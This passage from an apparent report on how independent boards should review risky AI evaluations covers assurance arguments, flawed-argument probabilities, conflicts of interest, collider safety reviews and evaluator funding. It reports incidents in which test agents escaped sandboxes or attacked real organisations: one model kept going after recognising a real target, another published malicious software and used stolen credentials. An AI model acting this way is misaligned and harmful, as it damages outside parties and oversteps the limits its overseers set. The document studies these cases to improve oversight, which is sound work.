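The undercutting example is close to what happened before OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the models had first broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A review of the network settings alone could have missed this. The board would also have had to ask whether the models could find unknown flaws. Cyber evaluations are partly meant to measure that ability, and the better a model is at it, the less protection the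 isolation provides.

The label a board member gives a doubt, such as "rebuttal" or "undercutting", matters less than the doubt itself. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that its own standard uses these terms in two different senses. Members should therefore write each doubt as a full sentence, so that the evaluator knows what it has to answer.

### Common weaknesses

The standard lists six attributes that determine whether evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. They help a board search for defeaters and give more useful criticism. An evaluator can do more with "your evidence covers only your own systems" than with "insufficient argument". The examples here are invented, except for the 34-hour effort by an agent in AISI's exercise.

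| Attribute | Example of a weakness in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The case deals with attacks on the evaluator's systems and ignores everybody else's |
| Dependency | Two reports agree that the sandbox is closed, but both authors relied on the same configuration file |
| Definition | The safety claim holds for one-hour runs, but an agent can keep up an attack for 34 hours |
| Directness | The evaluator offers staff training records as evidence that the sandbox works |
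| Relevance | The clean test runs come from an older model |
| Robustness | The estimated risk is just under the limit, and a small error would put it over |

William Greenwell and colleagues catalogued faulty reasoning in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Six of their fallacies seem especially likely in a case for an evaluation:

- Arguing from ignorance. The evaluator says that nobody has reported an incident, when nobody was looking for one.
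- Ignoring available counter-evidence. The evaluator leaves out its own published results on cheating.
- Appeal to common practice. The evaluator defends open internet access on the ground that other evaluators allow it.
- False dichotomy. The evaluator offers a choice between full internet access and no test, although a list of approved sites would be a third option.
- Fallacious composition. The evaluator shows that email, web browsing and software installation are each harmless, and concludes that an agent with all three is harmless.
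- Pseudo-precision. The evaluator gives the chance of an incident as 0.37% when it doesn't know whether the true figure is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

Arguing from ignorance is the hardest to catch, because a record without incidents looks reassuring. It also affects the calculation, later in this section, of how much a series of clean runs can prove.

### What to do with a doubt

Finding a defeater, or a reason to doubt a claim, does not settle whether the test should go ahead. Goodenough and colleagues propose judging a claim by which of these doubts its author has removed, a method called *eliminative argumentation*. They applied it to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. A design review had found no ambiguities, and the logs recorded no user errors. They identified six doubts at the most detailed level, such as whether the experts had reviewed the current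 design, and treated four as removed. The remaining two were whether the people in the trials were typical users and whether they used the device under typical conditions.

Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4|6, or "four out of six". This is a count of doubts, not a two-thirds chance that the claim is true. On this view, a successful test counts only for the particular doubts it removes, so a board can ask which doubt each piece of evidence was meant to answer.

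The count of answered doubts is easy to inflate. An evaluator could add forty trivial doubts, answer them all, and report 44|46, meaning 44 of 46 doubts answered, while the two serious ones remained. Goodenough and colleagues say they are mainly interested in the doubts still standing. A board should likewise read the list of remaining doubts rather than rely on the score.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has stricter rules. Even a vague doubt such as "I think there is something wrong here" keeps the affected part of the case open until somebody investigates (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). If the doubt proves mistaken, the case's author records why, so that later reviewers don't have to repeat the work. If it proves correct, the author changes the argument or the system, or openly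 accepts the problem as a residual risk if it is small enough.

These rules suit an oversight board because they prevent an evaluator from answering a hard question with a promise to consider it, and they leave a record of who accepted which risk. But Bloomfield and colleagues say their report does not cover how to search for defeaters systematically, which they compare to looking for hazards in a machine. A board can therefore follow every rule and still approve a bad case because nobody thought of the relevant defeater.

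A board can find more doubts by assigning someone to look for them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends dividing a risk assessment between a "blue" team that tries to be objective and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. For an evaluation, the red team could start by asking, "Suppose the agent attacked a stranger last night. How did it do it?" A member who has to answer that question is less likely to overlook a possible route of attack than one who only has to say whether the case seems convincing.

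Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about the misuse of a model for cyber attacks. One claim is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but the evidence for it has a defeater, or reason for doubt. For illustration, the paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly the monitoring detects an attack, not whether it can. A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would then ignore this doubt when weighing the evidence.

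Whether slow detection is a minor problem depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. In one of the incidents described below, malicious software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A monitor that took a day would have been far too slow. According to the paper, Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds based on the system and the decision at stake. For an evaluation, the board should insist on being told how fast the monitoring must work, and why, before it sees how well the monitoring performed. *Defeater Cards*, a 2026 paper, addresses the related problem of how to characterise and manage defeaters.

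### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an evaluator claims that a test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. Ord and colleagues point out that a figure like this holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The true probability also includes the chance of harm when the argument is flawed:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The evaluator reports P(X | A), the chance of harm (X) if the argument is sound (A). P(X | not A) is the chance of harm if the argument is flawed.

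In a hypothetical case, an evaluator claims that the chance of harm is one in a million. The board thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of harm if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, or about eleven times what the evaluator claimed.

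The table shows what happens if the evaluator improves different parts of the case.

| Change to the case | Chance of harm, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Claimed risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion | 10 |
| Chance of a flaw falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Chance of harm given a flaw falls from 1% to 0.1% | 2 |
| Both the chance of a flaw and the harm given a flaw fall tenfold | 1.1 |

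Making the reported risk a thousand times smaller removes only one-eleventh of the total risk. The evaluator can reduce the total much more by having someone check the argument, which lowers the chance of a flaw, or by adding a safeguard that still works if the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues developed the method for unlikely catastrophes in general, and tested it on particle-collider experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had put one such risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it reported. Five years after the collider began running, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. It had treated the survival of the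 Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe a universe in which their planet had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was still tiny, but nobody could have known from the flawed argument alone that the collider was safe.

Very small probability estimates deserve little weight by themselves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that any human argument contains a mistake is vastly greater than that.

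One objection is that if every argument might be flawed, this reasoning seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. AI agents are different because they have already attacked real systems. Another objection is that the extra uncertainty could also mean the risk is lower than the evaluator said. But a reported figure close to zero has almost no room to fall, so most corrections raise it.

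The effect is smaller when the reported risk is already substantial. If an evaluator puts the chance of an incident at 1%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument makes little difference, but a larger chance can matter. In the invented fine-tuning test from the previous section, the expected costs exceed the benefit once the chance of an incident passes 4%. If the chance is 1% when the argument is sound and 20% when it is flawed, the board would have to reject the test once it put the chance of a flaw above about 16%. A chance that high is plausible for a new environment that nobody outside the project has inspected.

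To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the theory, the model and the calculations. In an evaluation:

- The theory is the general belief behind the case, for instance that models with alignment training will respect limits nobody has told them about.
- The model is the evaluator's picture of this particular test, including which machines can connect to what.
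- The calculations can go wrong even when the rest is right. If the chance of an incident is 1 in 1,000 per run and the evaluator plans 300 independent runs, the chance of at least one incident is about 26%. A case that reports only the first figure badly understates the risk.

Experts make modeling errors even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

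A second, independent argument can still support the conclusion if the first one fails. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider works this way. The first argument is that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and evidence from cosmic rays already rules out dangerous charged black holes. If they were both stable and neutral, observations of dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kind. An evaluator can similarly close the network and install a monitor that stops the agent if it gets out. The second safeguard helps much less if both depend on the same configuration, because one mistake would then disable both.

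### What a run of clean tests shows

Evaluators can also point to their record. Suppose an evaluator has done 300 runs without an incident (an invented figure). If each run independently has a probability *p* of an incident, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time.

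The rule shows how little a short record proves. Ten clean runs are compatible with an incident rate of up to 26%, and 100 clean runs with a rate of up to 3%. An evaluator would need about three million clean runs to support a claimed incident rate of one in a million from the record alone. In practice, a claim that small always depends on an argument, so the calculation from Ord and colleagues applies to it.

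The rule assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the 300 clean runs came from an older model and the evaluator now switches to Mythos 5. At a rate of 1%, a board would expect less than one incident in 43 runs, but AISI observed out-of-scope actions in nine of 43, or 21%. The 1% figure was calculated correctly for the old model, but the evaluator had no runs of Mythos 5 to show that it still applied.

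Earlier runs don't necessarily show that the environment is secure for a new model, because a weak agent may never test its restrictions. If the agent gets stuck on the first step of a task, it won't discover that its machine can reach the internet, and a hundred such runs would look the same on an open network as on a closed one. New tools, longer runs or different instructions can invalidate the record for the same reason. A board should restart the count after such a change, unless the evaluator can explain why the earlier runs still apply.

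The value of a clean record also depends on whether staff would notice incidents. Runs that nobody examines support no upper bound on the incident rate. If staff would catch only half of incidents, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

### The environments that were connected to the internet

Anthropic learned in July 2026 that it had been relying on such a record. After OpenAI's disclosure, it began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three took place in or around test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run evaluations for Anthropic.

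The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but its instructions did not limit where the model could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection. The earliest incidents dated from April.

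| Model | Runs | What the agent did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, took login credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
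| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The false premise made an attack on outsiders possible. It also made one more likely, because agents that believed they had no internet access mistook the real systems they reached for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 took evidence to the contrary, including unfamiliar certificates on its connections and a system date in 2026, as signs that somebody had staged the environment. In the formula from Ord and colleagues, the chance of harm was close to zero if the premise was true, so nearly all the risk came from the possibility that it was false. The instructions increased the expected harm in that case.

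Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two companies could have tested every route to the internet before the runs began, watched the logs in real time, or reviewed transcripts and network records more thoroughly. A board could have asked for all of these. It could also have asked for a web search of the fictional company's name, which would have revealed the real company that Opus 4.7 later attacked. Mythos 5's attack relied on fictional instructions that told employees to install a package that didn't exist. If the evaluator had checked the public registry and reserved the name, that attack would have failed.

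A board should not use six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, as the chance that an agent with an open connection attacks somebody. The 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have obtained access, apparently a wider group than the runs on misconfigured machines. The failures also were not independent. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One bad configuration can affect every run that uses it, so a large number of runs may amount to only a few real tests of whether the environments are closed.

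The clean record before the review proved very little, because nobody inside or outside had noticed an incident to report. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Most of what is public about the causes comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) attribute their main findings to Anthropic's post, so they do not independently confirm it. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and was also conducting its own investigation. Anthropic was discussing a further review with METR. Anthropic's post does not explain what each company had understood about the connection. A board would need to know this to decide who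 should check the connection next time.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, where the models broke out through a vulnerability. The contrast is fair about the route, since the Claude models used a connection that was already open, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 identified the target as real and continued, although in two it justified this by concluding that the real company must be part of the exercise. A board that fully accepted the operational explanation would fix the network but neglect what the agent does when it finds a way out.

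### Whether structured review rewards tidy documents

Evaluators may learn to write documents that pass this procedure. Two of the five steps concern presentation, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group admits that reviews often turn into rounds of comments on it. Software can make the problem worse. The basic logical check in the tool that Bloomfield and colleagues describe covers whether evidence is present and leaves its quality to human judgement. The tool also treats each step in the reasoning as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater, so a reviewer who says nothing has in effect approved every step. An inquiry into the fatal 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod found much the same fault in that aircraft's safety case.

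A written case for the Irregular tests could easily have passed the first three steps. Its main claim would have been that the agents couldn't harm outsiders, supported by the statement that the environment had no internet access. The evaluator could have attached a description of the environment and the model's instructions, and both would have matched that statement. A careful evaluator with a badly written case might have had more trouble getting approval.

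Reviewers can answer the objection only by testing premises directly. For the Irregular environments, someone outside the project could have logged in to the machines that the agents would use and tried to reach a server on the internet. The tester would have to do this in the final version of the environment, shortly before the runs, and on more than one machine, since one closed machine doesn't show that the others are closed. To check the monitoring, the board could ask someone to open a connection deliberately and see how long the staff take to notice.

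Direct tests also have limits. No connection test would have revealed the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's models used, and nobody can test every assumption in a long case. The structured argument helps the board choose what to test. Once the evaluator has set out which claims depend on which premises, members can see which single premise would invalidate the whole case if it were false, and test that one first.

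## Who can sit on the board without a stake in the result

Members of an oversight board decide which premises to test and how hard to press the evaluator, so it matters which result they would prefer. A *stake* is anything that makes a member prefer one result to another. It can influence even an honest member's review, because a risk-benefit case rests on estimates that nobody can make precise, and a small bias in one of them can change the result.

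In the invented fine-tuning test, the benefit exceeded the cost as long as the chance of changing the developer's decision was above 0.8%. A member who believes strongly in testing might in good faith estimate that chance at 2% where a detached reader would say 0.7%, and so approve a test that shouldn't run. A member with shares in the developer could, also in good faith, put the chance of an incident at 5% instead of 1%. That would raise the expected cost to £1.2 million, against a benefit of £1 million, and stop a test that might have delayed a profitable release.

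### Five kinds of stake

A financial stake is the easiest to recognise, and the direction of the bias depends on where the money comes from. Someone who hopes for more paid work from the evaluator has a reason to approve its tests, while someone who owns part of the developer has a reason to find fault with them.

A career can depend on a test even if no money is involved. A young researcher may want a job at the evaluator, or plan to publish papers based on its results. A prominent critic of AI companies gains standing if a test finds something alarming. Both would rather see the test go ahead.

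Friendship mostly affects which questions board members ask. A member who has worked with the evaluator's staff and knows they are careful may believe them when they say the sandbox has no internet access, without asking for the connection test a stranger would have requested.

Shared belief in the project's mission is harder to deal with, because competent reviewers often hold it. A reviewer who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that tests are the best warning available, will find almost any test worthwhile. There is also a bias in the other direction, since someone who regards evaluations as publicity for AI companies will see no benefit to weigh against the risk.

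A member may also depend on the evaluator or the developer for access. Researchers need a developer's permission to study unreleased models, and a member whose laboratory relies on that permission may avoid annoying the company. Even people who refuse the company's money can have this stake. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research stood by their findings after investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report.

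### What each remedy can remove

| Stake | Most useful remedies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Recusal, sale of shares, pooled funding | Members may still depend on the fund |
| Career | A single fixed term, a ban on later jobs with the evaluator or developer | Members may still need work in the same field |
| Friendship | Recusal, outside appointment | In a small field, most experts know each other |
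| Shared belief | Outside appointment of people who disagree | Nobody is without beliefs |
| Dependence for access | Recusal, members who need no access | The evaluator itself still depends on the developer |

Recusal, in which a member stays out of a particular case, works for a stake that is specific and occasional. It fails when all the members have the same stake, such as a belief that AI safety matters, because the board can't recuse everyone.

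Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Disclosure is still necessary, because a chair cannot exclude someone over a tie that nobody has mentioned, and MIT (2017) tells its researchers that proper management of a conflict depends on full and prompt disclosure. But if no one acts on the information, disclosure can do harm. In experiments described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

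If an outside body appoints the board's members, the evaluator can't choose reviewers it expects to agree with it. Fixed, non-renewable terms help keep members independent once they are appointed. If the evaluator decides who gets a second term, members nearing the end of their first have a reason to agree with it.

Pooled funding means that companies don't pay their own reviewers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would both select and pay the people who assess AI models, with a top company contributing roughly $10 million to $50 million. Having the fund select the assessors matters as much as having it pay them, because if companies still picked their own, an assessor who wanted more work would still have to please them. An undercover test of paid review boards in medicine, described later, gives some idea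 of how badly reviews can go when reviewers depend on clients for work.

### The collider reviews

Physicists had to look for safety reviewers without a stake in the result before AI evaluators did. This was especially hard because nearly everyone qualified to judge whether a particle collider was safe belonged to the field that wanted to run it.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides the nuclei of heavy atoms such as gold. In 1999, after press reports that it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to examine the possibility. They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study. Busza also led PHOBOS, one of the four experiments due to run on the collider.

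The four reviewers considered three disasters: a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a *strangelet*. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. If one were stable and negatively charged, it could attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing. The reviewers argued from theory that small strangelets are probably unstable, that a stable one would probably have a positive charge and so repel nuclei, and that a very hot collision is unlikely to form one. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it. *Reviews of Modern Physics* published their analysis in 2000, so the journal's referees provided an outside check, though the collider started running the same year.

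In a separate argument, three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used the survival of stars to derive the limit of two in a billion per year mentioned in the previous section.

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, went through a similar process for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A study group reported in 2003 that the machine was safe. In 2008 five physicists, four of them at CERN, updated the work. They argued that cosmic rays had already produced far more collisions of this kind on Earth than the LHC ever would, and they used the chain of independent arguments described earlier to address black holes. Five other scientists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then checked the report for CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which endorsed it. CERN called these reviewers independent, although at least one worked on ALICE, one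 of the LHC's detectors.

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to the level of risk that his colleagues seemed willing to accept. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the limit from Dar and colleagues by the number of people who would die. Over ten years of operation the limit came to two in 100 million. With six billion people on Earth,

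> 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment whose expected death toll could be as high as 120. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with the rules for protecting the public from radiation, the chance of catastrophe would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting the lives of future generations. That is about two million times stricter than the limit Dar and colleagues offered as reassurance.

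The figure of 120 expected deaths is an upper bound, not an estimate, and Kent acknowledged that the Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical arguments that they thought ruled out a catastrophe altogether. Neither fact weakens his main point, which is that knowing how strange quarks behave gives a physicist no special authority on how many expected deaths are acceptable. He wanted society to agree on a limit well before anyone proposed such an experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

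The law professor Eric Johnson, who wrote *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, asked in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) what a court should do if someone sued to stop the LHC. The judge could not follow the physics, and almost any witness who could would have a professional interest in the machine. Johnson suggested that judges look at the conditions under which scientists had produced the safety argument, including who employed them and what they stood to lose, though he didn't claim to have found an error in it. As one sign of pressure, Elizabeth Kolbert reported in a 2007 *New Yorker* article on the LHC that CERN officials had instructions to describe the probability of destroying the world as zero, where they might otherwise have called it very small.

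Physicists had a good reply to the concern about conflicts of interest. In 1999 hardly anyone outside nuclear and particle physics could have said whether a strangelet would be stable, so a panel without insiders would have had no conflicts but couldn't have caught mistakes. Whether a physical argument is right also doesn't depend on who makes it. The reviewers published their calculations and relied on public observations of the Moon and stars, so anyone with the training could check their work.

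Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, found the gap in the argument from survival, and neither worked on the collider. This supports the physicists' claim that outsiders could check their work, but Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. A published safety argument protects the public only if a critical reader examines it before the experiment starts.

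The reply is weaker for AI. An evaluator's case depends on machine settings, on logs, and on methods that it may have good reason to keep secret. Outsiders without access can't check these the way Tegmark and Bostrom could check an argument about stars. If only the board sees the evidence, its members' motives matter more than the physicists' did.

### A small pool of people

AI has a similar shortage of disinterested experts. In the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) wrote that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies. She added that most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and that academics often rely on corporate partnerships for computing power.

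Even fewer people work on risk, and their personal and financial ties overlap. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR's home page once listed as an adviser, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, shortly before ARC's evaluations team tested Anthropic's Claude. A board member in his position would have to stay out of any case involving an Anthropic model, though none of these ties shows that anybody judged a test wrongly.

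Evaluators can't simply review each other either. METR names AISI among its funders and works with it as a partner. If AISI had asked a METR employee to review its July exercise, that person would have been judging an organisation that helps fund their employer.

METR and Apollo Research have both published rules on conflicts of interest, and they take nearly opposite views of payment. METR's refusal of company money extends to donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, on the view that evaluation should become a normal, properly paid industry. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four limits:

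- Apollo accepts no work in which payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from an organisation whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in that organisation stays out of the evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

A company can't punish Apollo for a particular finding by withholding the fee, but it can hire another evaluator next time. METR has no fee at stake, but the company can still deny it access. METR's arrangement seems somewhat safer for a board, because a board member who takes no company money and needs no access avoids both problems, while an evaluator's staff can't avoid needing access. Neither approach deals with friendship or shared belief, which a check of members' finances wouldn't reveal.

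### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, these questions became a public argument about *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them. Six days later, the company announced that the first would be the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

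Accenture already did other business with Anthropic. The two had announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on it. If Accenture found Claude unsafe, it could therefore hurt sales in another part of its own business. NPR pointed out that the companies did not address this in their press releases on the evaluation work.

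On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter set three minimum conditions for evaluating organisations. The leading AI companies should not own or govern them, they should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and no payment or reward should depend on what they find. Accenture plainly has trouble meeting the condition on other business.

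To explain its choice, Anthropic said that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform the testing, and that there was no settled way yet to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now, but wanted the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. The deal isn't exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so other evaluators can look at the same models. Accenture's size is also a point in its favor, because it could survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a small nonprofit that lost access to the main developers might have little left to do.

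That last argument works only if the people doing the evaluation are insulated from the people selling Claude, and the public announcements don't explain how they would be. Even a large firm has managers who dislike losing a client. Outsiders can check the letter's condition more easily than an internal barrier, which is a good reason to prefer the condition.

METR proposed to use its own money, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Critics faulted the other candidate over its commercial interests. An organisation that avoided both criticisms might not have the necessary skills.

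The companies also choose who evaluates them, and they negotiated over what those evaluators could say. A Reuters report in The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anybody says so.

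By 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto METR's findings on risks. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. This requirement doesn't address Accenture's commercial tie, which doesn't depend on owning shares.

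These arrangements concern who examines a developer. The same conditions make sense for a board that examines an evaluator, but its members should also have no significant business with either the evaluator or the developer of the model under test, because the two may want the board to reach opposite decisions.

### A membership that answers these problems

Existing AI ethics boards have between 5 and 22 members. Seven is a reasonable size for an evaluation board, since a smaller one gives each conflict too much weight and a larger one is hard to fill. The voting seats could go to:

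- two technical members who have run or secured tests of AI agents, but not for this evaluator
- a security specialist from outside the AI industry, such as someone who defends a hospital's network
- a risk analyst from a field such as aviation or nuclear power
- a specialist in research ethics
- someone who speaks for third parties who bear the risk
- a chair with experience of weighing disputed evidence and no ties to AI, such as a retired judge.

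Experts with a stake in the result can still advise the board without a vote. They can tell it how likely an agent is to escape, answer questions, and leave the room before the voting members decide whether that likelihood is acceptable. The board can then use the expert knowledge that the physicists rightly defended, without letting insiders make a decision that Kent thought they had no special right to make.

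The person in the third-party seat should change with the test. For AISI's July exercise, it should have been a maintainer of open-source software, who might well have asked what would happen if an agent wrote to people like him. For a trial of laboratory skills, it might be a public-health officer. An association of the people at risk should nominate the member, since an evaluator would be tempted to pick someone accommodating. This member also has a stake and may lean towards refusal, because the people he speaks for bear the risk but get little of the benefit. That bias is acceptable because he has only one vote out of seven and everyone knows about it. He still can't consent on behalf of every maintainer whom an agent might approach.

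Outside appointment is also the best available safeguard against a board whose members all share the same beliefs. The appointing body, perhaps a national academy, should look for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much evaluations help. It should take its time choosing them. Google closed its external AI council about a week after announcing it in 2019, after protests over two members. Meta used a special committee to find the first members of its Oversight Board and lets the public suggest new ones. Meta also pays for the board through a trust that it funded several years in advance, so it can't easily cut off the money after an unwelcome decision. An evaluation board should go further and draw on a pooled fund, with pay that is the same whether the board refuses or approves.

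Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice. For a board that reviews risky AI evaluations, a single term of four or five years would be better, with staggered starts so that experienced members overlap with new ones. Members should be removed only by a large majority and for a reason such as misconduct, never for how they voted on a case.

All this is expensive. If seven members each gave 25 days a year at £1,000 a day (invented figures), their pay would total £175,000 before any staff or security costs. The fine-tuning test in the earlier example had a net benefit of £600,000, so if the board reviewed only one such test a year, its members' pay would use up more than a quarter of that benefit. Several evaluators could share a board, but its members would then need to be independent of more developers and funders.

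The board also needs reserve members. If each of the two technical members had an independent 30% chance of a conflict in any given case, both would be out in 9% of cases, leaving no voting member who knows the subject well. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which tests AI models, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If the board took three weeks to find replacements, the delay would block such a test before release.

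Stricter rules also make members less expert. Requiring two years away from evaluators and developers would remove most financial and career ties, but a technical member would then have last worked on agents much weaker than Mythos 5. A one-year gap for the technical seats and two years for the rest is a tolerable compromise, although the two members best able to spot a flaw in the sandbox will probably still have friends among the people who built it.

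## What reviewers need to see and to know

A reviewer with no stake in a test can still approve a bad one after reading only a summary of it. The best evidence on how much more than a summary reviewers need comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. METR was reviewing a developer, whereas an oversight board would review an evaluator, such as METR itself. But both jobs involve judging a written argument on evidence that mostly belongs to the people who wrote it.

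### Five reviews of Anthropic's arguments

The first two reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as poisoning its successors' training data, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, has advised METR. METR reviewed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and covered a newer model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

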